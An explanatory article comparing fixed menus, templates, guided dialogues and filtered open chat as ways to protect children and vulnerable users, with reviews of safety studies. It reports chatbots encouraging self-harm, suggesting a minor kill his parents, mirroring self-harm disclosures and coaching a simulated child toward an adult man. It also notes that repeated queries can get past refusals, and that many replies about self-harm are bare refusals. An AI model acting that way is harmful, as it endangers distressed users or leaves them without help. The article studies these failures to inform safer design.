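# Restricting open-ended AI chat to protect children and other vulnerable users

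## What does it mean to narrow what a chatbot can say?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in text or speech. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, run on a large language model, a system that learns from enormous amounts of text and can reply to almost any message. Adults value that breadth, but it worries parents and regulators when the user is a child or is in poor mental health. Some providers now offer the same model in more than one *deployment mode*, each with its own limits on what users can enter and what the system can return. In an *open mode*, users can type or say anything and the model composes its replies, limited only by safety training and filters. In a *narrow mode*, the provider restricts the input, the output or both, for example with menus or replies written beforehand by a person. In the best-known case, Character.AI, a platform for chatting with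 invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end "open-ended" chat for users under 18 (Nolan, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, 2025).

The first chatbots were narrow. ELIZA, from the 1960s, picked scripted responses based on keywords in what people typed. Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Lighthouse*, call such systems "answer-closed" because people author, vet or configure every output before release. These systems behave predictably within their scope but handle unforeseen questions poorly. Such systems remain common in mental health care. *Current Landscape of Mental Health Conversational Agents From a Trauma-Informed Care Lens*, a review of published studies, covered 28 chatbots, of which 16 ran on rules alone, nine mixed rules with generation and only one was fully generative.

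### How a language model composes a reply

A language model builds each reply one token at a time rather than choosing from a stock of replies. A token is a word or piece of a word. Given the conversation so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. After "I'm sorry that school feels", for example, the token "so" might have a probability of 30 per cent and "heavy" 5 per cent (the figures are invented). This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same message can get different replies, and Aydin and colleagues note that replies vary even under settings that should make them identical.

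A chatbot has too many possible replies to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different strings of twenty tokens, the length of a sentence or two. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but if just ten tokens make sense at each step, there are still 10^20 possible replies of that length.

Testers therefore have to sample, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out how thin the sample is: hundreds to thousands of queries in a typical test, against billions a day in use. They write the chance of at least one bad reply across *n* queries as

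1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability that query *i* draws a bad reply. Suppose every p is one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 messages then has about a 1 per cent chance of turning up the problem, while a million real messages will produce around ten cases. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast such risks from small tests. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts landed within a factor of ten. So a developer can estimate roughly how often a model will go wrong, but the wording stays unknown until the model produces it.

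Writers scripted 8,000 lines for Hello Barbie, a talking doll that the toy company Mattel planned to release in 2015. TechRepublic's *Wi-Fi-enabled 'Hello Barbie' records conversations with kids* pointed readers to the dialogue, which filled more than 260 pages. A parent could have read everything the doll would say.

### Two scales and five designs

*Input freedom* is how much a user can choose to say, from picking a button to writing free text. *Output freedom* is how much the system can compose, from text fixed in advance to newly generated text. The two often differ, but they are easy to confuse because a plain menu allows little of either.

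Children could say anything to the Hello Barbie doll, but it could reply only with prewritten lines. *Barbie Wants to Get to Know Your Child* (Vlahos, 2015) describes how this worked. A child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke. Software turned the speech into text, searched it for keywords that the writers had listed, and played the line attached to them.

In the reverse case, a story app for small children might have six picture buttons, each of which sends a hidden instruction to a language model. The child cannot type anything, but the model still generates every word on the screen. A parent who sees only the buttons cannot tell how free the model's output is.

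Most real products resemble one of five designs.

| Design | What the user can enter | What the system can return |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | One of a few buttons | Text fixed in advance |
| Authored replies | Free text or speech | One of a stock of replies that a person wrote or approved |
| Template | Buttons or free text | An authored frame with gaps that the model fills |
| Bounded generation | Usually free text | New text, confined to one topic or one step of a planned dialogue |
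| Filtered open chat | Free text or speech | New text on any subject, minus what the filters block |

These categories can overlap. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a paper on patient support chatbots in the European Union, describes systems that retrieve an answer from a repository of approved documents and may then use a language model to summarise or paraphrase it. The retrieved answer is an authored reply, but if the model rewords it, the system counts as bounded generation. Products also mix input types. Most of the 39 studies in *Current Landscape and Future Directions for Mental Health Conversational Agents for Youth* concerned chatbots that accepted free text alongside quick options.

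### One message, five designs

A 13-year-old might tell a chatbot late on a Sunday that school has become unbearable. The child could be worried about an unfinished essay, have been bullied for months, or be thinking about suicide, and may not be ready to say which.

A fixed menu gives a child nowhere to describe a problem in their own words. The child might instead tap "School", then "Someone is being mean to me", and reach a page written by a psychologist, with a helpline number. The page may be excellent, but every child who taps that button gets the same one. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth, told Stephanie Hepburn of the site CrisisTalk that this is why such tools fail to capture the person using them: "Everybody gets the same content". If no button matches the problem, the child gets no help from the menu, and the provider never learns that anyone was in trouble.

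With authored replies, the child can write the sentence, but the answer depends on whether the software matches it to a suitable reply. Vlahos reports that Hello Barbie's writers had a line that suggested talking to a grown-up if a child mentioned being bullied, which is sensible if thin. But this child did not write "bullied". Software that recognises only the word "school" might return a cheerful question about favourite subjects. If nothing matches, the child gets a fallback. One of Hello Barbie's was "Really? No way!", which a person had approved, but not as a reply to this message. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* describes the same weakness in scripted mental health tools, which often misread ambiguous messages and return generic comforting phrases.

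A template might read, "It sounds as though ___ has been really hard. Is this about the work, other people, or something else?" The model fills the gap based on the child's message, so the reply at least reflects something the child wrote. But the model still generates the filler, and it could produce "being trapped with no way out", which fits the grammar but would be a dreadful thing to say to a distressed teenager. A provider can prevent this by making the model choose from an approved list of fillers, which in effect turns the template into a large set of authored replies. Either way, the reply to a child who writes a whole paragraph about one teacher will reflect only a few words of it.

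How bounded generation handles the message depends on where the boundary lies. A homework helper may use a scope classifier, a model that checks whether a message is on the permitted subject and redirects it if not. If the classifier rejects the message, the child reads that the tool only covers schoolwork. It may instead accept the message because it mentions school, and the chatbot then draws up a revision timetable. A *guided dialogue* moves through planned steps, each with its own purpose and permitted replies. If the current step is to find out what happened, the chatbot can write a new question about this child's week, which is probably the best reply any of the narrow designs can offer. But nobody will have checked that question, and a child who wants to go straight to the frightening part must wait for a step that covers it, unless the designers built a way to leave the sequence in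 an emergency.

Filtered open chat can do the most. The model can ask what happened, find out that the problem started in a group chat and help draft a message to a teacher. It can also agree that school is unbearable and that there is no point in going. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) analysed 1,674 dialogues between simulated users and Replika, a companion chatbot, which people use for an ongoing personal relationship. Replika's replies frequently mirrored or normalised disclosures, including self-harm and food restriction, when they should have redirected the user. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of ten models in companion roles, the average rate of unsafe results rose from 9.80 per cent at one turn to 28.14 per cent at seven. The researchers built those scenarios to probe for failures, so the rates would be lower for an ordinary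 child. A content filter is little help with the opening message, because "unbearable" contains nothing for it to block.

### Filters, refusals, time limits and bans

A *content filter* blocks particular harmful messages but leaves the conversation otherwise open. A narrow mode allows only what its designers have included, such as the options on a fixed menu. The difference matters most for harms that nobody thought of in advance, which a fixed menu prevents but a filter lets through because it was not built to block them.

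Some checks also require a reply to include certain content. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) sets out four rules that clinicians finalised for generated replies in mental health chatbots. One requires a recognised crisis resource whenever the user is in crisis or the context is self-harm. Another forbids dosing instructions for any medication named in the reply. A reply on any topic can satisfy all four rules.

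In refusal training, developers train the model itself further until it is likely, though not guaranteed, to decline certain requests. Jones and colleagues found that a query the model refuses on most attempts can sometimes yield useful instructions if someone submits it repeatedly.

A time limit restricts how long a person can talk, but not what the chatbot can say. Character.AI set one for teenagers, initially two hours a day, before ending their access to open-ended chat. A ban removes the conversation. Headlines called the Character.AI change a ban, although the company kept under-18s on the platform and promised them other features, such as making stories and videos with the characters. *Age assurance*, which covers any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, only determines which mode each user gets.

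### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable user is someone who is more likely than a typical adult to be harmed by the same conversation because of age, state of mind or disability. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) focus on decision-making, describing vulnerability as a cognitive, emotional, physical or other susceptibility that can affect a person's ability to make informed choices. They cover children, older people, people with disabilities and people in certain social or economic situations. They have no separate category for acute distress, and they treat disability as a long-term impairment, but an adult in acute distress, for example during a divorce, may be at more risk from a chatbot than most teenagers.

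These groups need different protection. Children are still learning to judge what is real and what lies behind an interaction, and according to the guidelines, they are particularly prone to forming attachments to AI. Most children also have an adult nearby who could step in, so a chatbot can usefully tell them to "talk to a grown-up", but that reply would not help an eighty-year-old widower.

Someone in mental distress may want to talk freely one day and need a crisis line a few days later. Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026) ran workshops with 32 people aged 18 to 30 for *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*. The participants wanted to choose between guided and open-ended conversation, expected the chatbot to detect risk, and thought it should act as a guide and never as a friend.

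For older people, the danger often comes from an ordinary request. *GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark, which is harmless for most users but a serious fall risk for someone unsteady. Five existing moderation systems caught between 5.7 and 38 per cent of the risky prompts in its benchmark. But the benchmark is strict, because it counts a prompt as unsafe whenever an identifiably older person raises a listed risk without mentioning precautions. Many capable 70-year-olds would resent a chatbot that applied that rule to them.

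Buttons and short fixed texts may suit a person with a cognitive or communication disability who finds it hard to compose a sentence. Other people with such disabilities use a chatbot mainly for its free text, for example to reword an email, which a fixed menu cannot do. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), a study of autistic users, attributes ChatGPT's appeal to the way it bridges their needs and the demands of a mostly non-autistic society, and finds risks tied to those same benefits.

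### Two kinds of harm

A single chatbot reply can cause immediate harm, and anyone who reads the transcript can identify which reply it was. Nolan reports a lawsuit in which two Texas families allege that a Character.AI chatbot told a minor to self-harm and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.

Dependence, by contrast, can grow over months even if every reply is acceptable. The Commission's guidelines warn that such psychological harm may accumulate without being immediately apparent. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, participants expressed dependence after they had confided their problems and received support. A reviewer checking those supportive replies one at a time would probably have passed them.

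The best causal evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session they found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Their sadness when conversations ended grew over the same period, and it grew faster with the warmer versions. People therefore grew more attached to something they enjoyed less. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health, but that does not show harm. The effects were also modest, and the study did not include children.

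Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained social use was associated with lower well-being, and less time spent with other people in person statistically accounted for most of that link. A survey cannot settle whether the chatbot crowded out friends or whether people without friends kept using the chatbot. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users, with no real children, over 30 simulated days. It found that short tests overstated safety most for adolescents, whose results kept getting worse late in the month. Emotional dependence tended to appear early in those simulations, which doesn't quite fit the idea that only long observation reveals it.

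Limits on output restrict individual replies, but dependence grows through warmth, memory and repeated visits, all of which a provider can encourage with a script. Hello Barbie's software stored children's answers so that the doll could bring them up days or weeks later. The lines that Mattel's writers approved, which any parent could read, included "Of course we're friends! Actually, you're one of my best friends."

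## How are menus, templates and guided dialogues built?

Most narrow modes run on a finite-state machine, which is a diagram of boxes and arrows that a program can follow. Each box is a *state*, a point in the conversation with its own question or message. Each arrow is a *transition*, which moves the conversation to another state when a certain kind of answer arrives. In symbols, the designer supplies a set of states S, a set of recognised inputs Σ, a starting state, one or more final states, and a transition function

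δ : S × Σ → S

so that δ(s, a) is the state that follows when the user gives input a in state s. An output function ω assigns each state its content. In a fixed menu, ω(s) is a finished text, but it can also be an instruction to a language model. In *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026), for example, ω returns a prewritten system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's words. The same kind of diagram can therefore run a telephone menu or steer a generative chatbot.

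### A bedtime dialogue in six states

Suppose a company wants a chatbot for eight-year-olds who are too worried to sleep. A small version (invented here) needs six states.

| State | What the child gets | Where the dialogue goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hello | "Is something keeping you awake?" | Yes → Topic; No → Goodnight |
| Topic | "What is it about?" | Recognised worry → When; unclear → Topic again, with picture buttons |
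| When | "Is it happening now, or might it happen?" | Now → Person; Might → Calm |
| Calm | A breathing exercise, then "How do you feel?" | Better → Goodnight; Same → Person |
| Goodnight | A closing line | End |
| Person | Ways to reach a trusted adult or a helpline | End |

A child who types "I've got a spelling test" passes through Hello, Topic, When and Calm and reaches Goodnight in a few minutes. Another child might type "the thing from before", which matches no arrow, so the designer needs a *fallback*, a transition for input that the program doesn't recognise. Here, Topic repeats with pictures for school, friends, family, monsters and "something else", and if the child still doesn't choose, the dialogue moves to Person. A strict finite-state machine has no counter for attempts, so the builders must add a separate state for the second try or keep a counter outside the machine.

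Children can disclose something serious at any point, so a safety check runs on every message before the state machine processes it. If the check detects danger, the dialogue jumps to Person from whatever state it is in. Some messages will get past the check. "What if mummy doesn't wake up" is an ordinary fear at bedtime, but a child sitting beside an unconscious parent could type the same words. A check for self-harm would let the message through, and Topic would file it under family. The question in When is meant to separate the two cases, because otherwise the child with the unconscious parent would get a breathing exercise.

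The hardest state to write is Person, which directs the child to someone who can help. "Go and get a grown-up" is bad advice if the child is afraid of the grown-up, so this state also needs a way to reach someone outside the home, through a helpline that is open at bedtime.

### Frames and slots

A plain state machine asks its questions in a fixed order. If a child answers Hello with "I'm scared about the spelling test tomorrow", the program will still ask the Topic and When questions, though the child has already answered both. GUS, a travel-booking program that Daniel Bobrow and colleagues at Xerox described in 1977, avoided this with a *frame*, a form whose blanks are called slots. The frame for a return trip had slots for the destination, the dates and the departure times. Customers could fill several slots in one sentence, and the program asked only about the empty ones.

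Modern systems can follow a flowchart and still skip questions the user has already answered. *FloCA* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that leads users through troubleshooting flowcharts. The agent compares the user's opening message with the arrows leaving the first box, follows any arrow the message supports, and repeats this until it reaches a question the user hasn't answered.

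### Matching a message to an approved reply

When users write freely, the program has to match each message to one of the inputs in Σ, which is called *intent classification*. In the traditional method, writers list example sentences for each intent, such as "worried about school", and developers train a small classifier on them. The classifier scores every intent against each new message. If the highest score passes a threshold, the program sends the reply written for that intent. Otherwise, it uses the fallback.

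A large language model can do the sorting from a handful of examples, with no further training. *A Piece of Theatre* (2024) describes cyberbullying lessons that teachers designed, in which the software gives the model the teacher's categories and asks it to reply with only a category name, or "none" if nothing fits. The software uses the reply to choose the next branch of the lesson. A model also writes the chatbot's reaction, following the teacher's examples. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) tested the same kind of sorting for a simulated child that helpline trainees practise with, but used only 12 example messages, far too few to estimate how often the sorting would fail.

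*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, a review of 100 studies of young people and AI by Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), describes a stricter design. The model judges only whether an answer is relevant and clear, and every question stays exactly as its writers left it, so the child never reads anything the model composed. In the bedtime dialogue, "my tummy feels funny about tomorrow" would pass, and "potato" would bring up a fixed request to try again. Saha and colleagues point out that constrained systems in general can still make errors. Here, a model that mistook "now" for "might" would do harm even though it wrote nothing.

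Writing an intent for each approved text becomes impractical when there are hundreds. *Retrieval* instead searches the collection for the text closest in meaning to the user's message. Typically, software converts the message and every approved text into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and returns the closest text. The closest text can still be a poor match, so retrieval also needs a minimum score and a fallback. One safeguard in the review is a verified dictionary, where a system looks up explanations for children instead of generating them. This protection weakens if a model then rewords the entry.

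### Templates and constrained decoding

A template with three gaps and ten approved fillers for each produces 1,000 sentences from only 30 fillers. Some will read oddly, and in languages such as German or Russian, a filler's ending may have to change to fit the sentence.

If a language model chooses the filler, *constrained decoding* can keep it to the approved list. Once the model has computed its token probabilities, the software works out the set A of tokens that a grammar, here meaning a set of rules for valid output, allows next. It sets every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

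p′(t) = p(t) / Σᵤ∈A p(u) if t is in A, and p′(t) = 0 otherwise

Suppose the model should label a child's worry as "school", "family" or "unclear", and each label is one token. The model gives "school" a probability of 0.20, "unclear" 0.15 and "family" 0.05. The remaining 0.60 goes to "Sounds", which would start a chatty sentence instead of giving a label. The permitted tokens' probabilities add up to 0.40, so rescaling them to sum to 1 gives "school" 0.50, "unclear" 0.375 and "family" 0.125. The software draws a token, updates the permitted set and continues.

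This guarantees the form of the output, but the label can still be wrong. Rescaling can also hide the fact that none of the permitted labels fits well. If "school" had a probability of 0.0008 and "family" 0.0002, and nothing else was permitted, rescaling would turn these into 80 and 20 per cent, which looks fairly confident. A careful developer therefore includes "unclear" among the labels and checks how much probability the permitted tokens had before rescaling.

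### A language model inside each state

In the freest kind of guided dialogue, the model writes its own words but works in only one state at a time. *Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot of this kind for a self-administered therapy. Its 12 states run from a greeting, through discussion of the user's feelings, to an exercise and a farewell, and each has its own goal and prompt. A model given a separate prompt judges whether the user has said enough to move on. The code also sets a minimum, such as two user messages about feelings, so that the conversation cannot move on too early. Users in a good mood skip the questions about what upset them. The program filters a collection of 27 exercises by the user's progress, and a model picks one and adapts it.

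The trial randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers, aged 17 to 73, to the 12-state version, a version with the same prompts merged into one, or GPT-4o with no therapeutic guidance. After eight days, users rated the 12-state version the most natural, at 3.96 out of 5, against 3.04 for the merged prompt and 3.21 for the unguided model. So a guided dialogue need not feel stiff. Its messages were also much shorter, averaging 230 characters against 409 and 635, which may explain much of the difference in ratings. The three versions did not differ significantly in trust, empathy, satisfaction or off-topic replies. The higher rating cannot be attributed to the states alone, because only the 12-state version had long-term memory and fitted exercises to the user.

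SuDoSys, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Structured Dialogue System for Mental Health*, takes its stages from Problem Management Plus, a World Health Organization counselling manual. At each turn, the program assembles an instruction from the current stage's guidance, notes on what the client has said so far, the new message and a form for the model to complete. The model returns updated notes, a reply and a number c, which is −1, 0 or 1. Code then changes the stage number s:

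s := s + c

The conversation can only stay at its current stage or move one stage forward or back. The notes work much like a GUS frame, except that the slots hold free sentences, where older systems accept only listed values. The model sometimes returned a form with faulty punctuation or added commentary, so Chen and colleagues built a repair step. Constrained decoding would have made that step largely unnecessary.

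The measured benefit was small. Twenty students who played clients rated SuDoSys 3.8 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 3.4 for the same base model without stages and 3.6 for a model trained on counselling dialogues. GPT-4 rated conversations with 148 simulated clients and gave 4.0, 3.8 and 3.9, in the same order. Both rated the model without stages slightly higher than SuDoSys for empathy. With only 20 students, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

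### What experts write and what the model composes

*Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of a dialogue experts still need to write, using chatbots that encourage adults to exercise. Fifteen research associates with psychology degrees wrote 1,876 lines of branching scripts on 26 topics, such as setting a goal or coping with bad weather. The scripts used motivational interviewing, which draws out a person's own reasons for changing, and cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits.

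In the first study, 43 adults tried four chatbots. One used fixed rules to follow the script. The other three used GPT-4o. The unaligned version was given only the topic, the fine-tuned version was trained further on the scripts, and the third had the topic's script in its prompt, with instructions to work through the branches in order. The ratings below are out of 5.

| Version | Expert questions asked | Topics completed | Empathy | Felt like motivational interviewing |
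|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 98.8% | 100% | 2.53 | 3.13 |
| Unaligned | 12.6% | 85.7% | 2.99 | 3.13 |
| Fine-tuned | 70.2% | 71.4% | 2.94 | 3.31 |
| Script in the prompt | 96.4% | 97.6% | 3.07 | 3.74 |

Putting the script in the prompt worked best. It kept nearly all the structure and improved the ratings, beating the rule-based chatbot on language quality, engagement and motivation to change. The fine-tuned version beat the rule-based chatbot significantly only on empathy. User feedback on a guided dialogue can be misleading, as the last column shows: people rated the rule-based and unaligned chatbots the same for how well they followed motivational interviewing, although the unaligned one asked only about one in eight of the experts' questions.

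The team then designed a lighter version, Script-Strategy Aligned Generation, or SSAG. Experts supply the topics, 501 questions and 203 pieces of advice, which together come to 704 lines, or 37.5 per cent of the full script. They do not write the branches or the reflections, in which a counsellor hands back what the client has just said. Each turn takes two steps. A model first chooses a strategy (ask a question, reflect or give advice), and a second model call then writes the reply. For a question or advice, it retrieves an expert's line and paraphrases it. For a reflection, it composes freely. (*FiSMiness* (2025), a design for emotional support, similarly divides each turn into recognising an emotion, choosing a strategy and writing the reply.)

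Sun and colleagues left reflections unrestricted because they consider them less risky than advice. That seems fair for a conversation about step counts, but it is much less safe for someone in distress, since Replika's harmful replies to disclosures of self-harm were often a kind of reflection too. Models also make errors when choosing a strategy. On one set of counselling transcripts, GPT-4 predicted the labelled strategy 50 per cent of the time and a fine-tuned GPT-4o 63.6 per cent. More than one strategy can suit a moment, so some of those errors would do no harm.

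The field study lasted ten days and had 21 participants. Everyone used the rule-based chatbot for five days and a language-model version for the other five, in varying order. One group's model had the full script, and the other group's used SSAG. The two model versions scored similarly for language quality (3.84 and 3.83) and empathy (3.54 and 3.70), and none of the differences was significant. But only about ten people used each version, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference.

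SSAG scored significantly higher than the rule-based chatbot on empathy (3.70 against 2.67) and usability (4.09 against 3.56), but not on the other five ratings. Over five days, motivation to exercise rose from 3.74 to 4.14 with SSAG and to 4.13 with the full script, but it also reached 4.07 with the rule-based chatbot. Average daily steps rose with both model versions and fell at first with the rule-based one, though five days is a short time to judge changes in walking.

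Nobody measured how much of the experts' time SSAG saves. The experts had written the whole script before the team selected the 704 lines, and a good question may well take longer to write than the reflection that precedes it.

### Keeping the model on the path

A developer can describe the whole dialogue in one prompt instead of building a state machine, but the model may then follow it less reliably. Zou and colleagues compared the two approaches using 484 test dialogues based on 12 troubleshooting flowcharts, with another model playing the user. They counted a dialogue as correct only if it covered every required step in order. GPT-5 managed this in 79.29 per cent of dialogues with the flowchart written out in its prompt, and in 90.88 per cent when code held the flowchart and allowed only the transitions drawn on it. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, went from 73.49 per cent to the same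 90.88, so with the flowchart in code it did better than GPT-5 with the flowchart in its prompt.

With the prompt alone, GPT-5 reached the right ending in 87.16 per cent of dialogues, but in about 8 per cent of all dialogues it did so after missing a required step. A missed step may not matter much when fixing a laptop, but in the bedtime dialogue it could be the question about whether the danger is happening now. Even with code, GPT-5 misread the user's answer and took a wrong arrow in 8.07 per cent of dialogues, though every arrow it took was on the diagram.

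The prompted version in the exercise study did much better, asking 96.4 per cent of the experts' questions, but its test was easier because it counted questions within a single topic and did not check their order. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test that uses constraints from real conversations, found that models follow even a single instruction less accurately as a conversation lengthens, and that the decline is much steeper when users add several instructions along the way. Models newer than GPT-5 may well keep to a prompt better, but a transition that the code doesn't contain is impossible however long the conversation runs.

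If a user interrupts to ask how to carry out a check, the agent in *FloCA* can also answer from a list of frequently asked questions and then resume from the same state. But it cannot go back, so a user who says "actually, I was wrong about that" cannot correct the earlier answer. That would be a serious fault in a dialogue for children, who often change their story as they work out what they want to say.

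### Effort, cost, languages and changes

These designs divide the work differently, and the table compares typical versions. The number of model calls is only a rough guide to running costs, which none of these studies measured.

| Design | What people write | Model calls per message | Adding a language | Changing the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu or authored replies | Every line and branch | None, or one to classify | Translate every line | Edit the line |
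| Template | Frames and fillers | None or one | Rework the grammar | Edit, then check the combinations |
| Retrieval | An approved collection | One search | Translate the collection | Add or remove an entry |
| SSAG | Topics, questions and advice | Two | Translate the lines and test the model | Edit the line, then test the paraphrases |
| Model inside each state | Prompts and rules for moving on | One or more | Mostly testing | Edit the prompt, then retest the state |

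A fixed menu costs almost nothing to run. SuDoSys gets its notes, stage decision and reply from one model call, while the 12-state chatbot makes extra calls to judge the user's answers and writes a summary every three messages. Longer prompts also add to the cost, and a version with the script in its prompt must process that script again at every turn. If users can be passed to the company's own staff, paying those staff will probably cost more than all the computing.

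Language models reduce the work of translation but do not remove it. Elahimanesh and colleagues wrote English prompts for a chatbot that conversed in Farsi, but they still needed more than 40 Farsi patterns to recognise ways of agreeing and refusing. In studies that Saha and colleagues reviewed, speech recognition failed on children's local accents, Hindi loanwords and regional names, so a chatbot could misunderstand children even if it wrote good Hindi.

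Authored replies are slow to write, but changing one doesn't affect the others. Editing a prompt can change every reply in the dialogue state it controls, and a new version of the underlying model can change replies even without an edit. Teams therefore have to retest their safeguards after each model update. Some of the organisations in the review could not afford repeated fine-tuning, so they either gave children static content that a person had checked or limited some of the model's functions to adults.

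## What risks does narrowing remove, and which remain?

A provider can try to protect children while keeping a chatbot open-ended, by relying on safety training, filters and an instruction that tells the model who the user is. Narrowing the chatbot with menus or state machines makes sense only if it protects children better than those measures do, so the comparison has to start with how well open-ended chatbots protect them now.

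### Open models and children's questions

For *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), Arif, Borah and Mihalcea wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might plausibly ask, such as whether it is okay to lie to make someone happy. They put the questions to 13 models, and another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for qualities such as safe content, suitable language and emotional support. Earlier tests were cruder. For example, *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) adapted 200 prompts from collections of harmful requests and graded how firmly each model refused. Grading refusals doesn't measure how well a model answers questions that children need answered, such as where babies come from.

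When nothing suggested that a child was asking, the 13 models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Scores rose by an average of 0.89 points when the wording made it obvious that a child was speaking, and by 1.67 when the system prompt said the user was aged 7 to 11, which brought every model above 3.8. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that stating the child's age also raised scores in tests by KORA, a benchmark project, by an average of 26 percentage points. A provider that knows a user's age can therefore raise its model's scores considerably by adding one sentence to the prompt.

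The best model averaged 4.98 out of 5, but the problem isn't solved. Nobody calibrated the judging model against expert scores, and an average can hide the replies that matter most. Of the replies about self-harm, 83.8 per cent refused without giving adequate guidance. Arif and colleagues also examined 65 replies to children whose parent or relative might be the one hurting them. About a quarter sent the child to a parent or family member without any caveat, and fewer than a third clearly named an adult outside the situation. Whoever writes the last state of the bedtime dialogue would have to think about that problem only once.

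*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used harder prompts and included some stronger models. Overall failure rates ranged from 2.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.4, but eight of the twelve categories concern people who use a model to harm a child, which a children's mode does little to prevent. Even Claude Fable 5 did worse in the four categories where the child is the user. It failed 26 per cent of prompts in which a child used it in place of a therapist and 17 per cent of those about emotional dependency. GPT-5.5 failed 44 per cent of the dependency prompts and 56 per cent of those that treat the AI as a person.

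Many of these failures are mild, because the benchmark measures how often a model engages with a risky prompt, regardless of how bad the reply is. It also doesn't penalise excessive caution. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tested a dummy chatbot that answered every prompt with the same one-line refusal, and 99.9 per cent of its replies passed. A fixed menu would presumably do about as well. A high safety score therefore shows that a narrow mode rarely engages with risky prompts, but not that it is any good.

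Finished products add their own instructions and filters, but they don't look much better. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* tested 11 popular apps in 1,144 conversations with a simulated child, and an AI judge failed 47 per cent of the conversations. Most apps did well on explicit subjects such as sexual abuse and hate speech, but seven of the eleven coached the simulated child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. Apps built for school did better than companions and general assistants, which gives some support for limiting a chatbot's purpose. KORA ran only four conversations for each risk in each app, so the grades for individual apps are rough.

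OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, an open mode with extra protections, in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* compared more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The model still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed and some got worse. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT altogether (Fried, *Not safe for kids*, 2026). The institute's verdict of "Unacceptable Risk" is partly a judgement about how much risk to accept, but the missing alerts are a clearer failure.

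### Teenagers in crisis

Saha and colleagues cite two studies to argue that existing safeguards give young people little assurance. In the first, *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025), a researcher posed as a teenager dealing with suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault or a substance problem, and held one conversation on each subject with each of 25 chatbots. Two paediatricians rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

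| | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response | 22% | 83% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the user to specific help | 11% | 73% |

The sample is small and dates from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so individual products may have changed since. But both groups offered open chat, so openness can't explain the gap between them. A provider might remove much of this risk by withdrawing companion characters from teenagers while still letting teenagers use an open assistant.

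A small pilot study, *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, is consistent with this. Two companion bots endorsed simulated teenagers' harmful proposals 58 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for eight bots in the role of therapist. All ten reacted immediately to explicit talk of suicide, but three supported a simulated depressed girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity".

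Evidence from real teenagers is harder to interpret. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7 per cent reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. This figure is based on the teenagers' own accounts, and a clinician reading the same conversations might reach a different figure.

### What filters miss

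The second study, *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested five moderation systems, the separate models that check messages for danger. It used 2,921 exchanges between young people and AI, of which 1,852 were risky. About a quarter of the exchanges came from the chat histories of volunteers aged 13 to 21, and a model generated the rest. The best system, Aegis, missed about one risky exchange in three. Saha and colleagues quote this figure, but Aegis achieved it only after the researchers supplied their own list of youth risks. With its default list, it missed more than half. OpenAI's moderation filter caught 5 per cent of the risky exchanges, though nine out of ten exchanges it flagged were risky.

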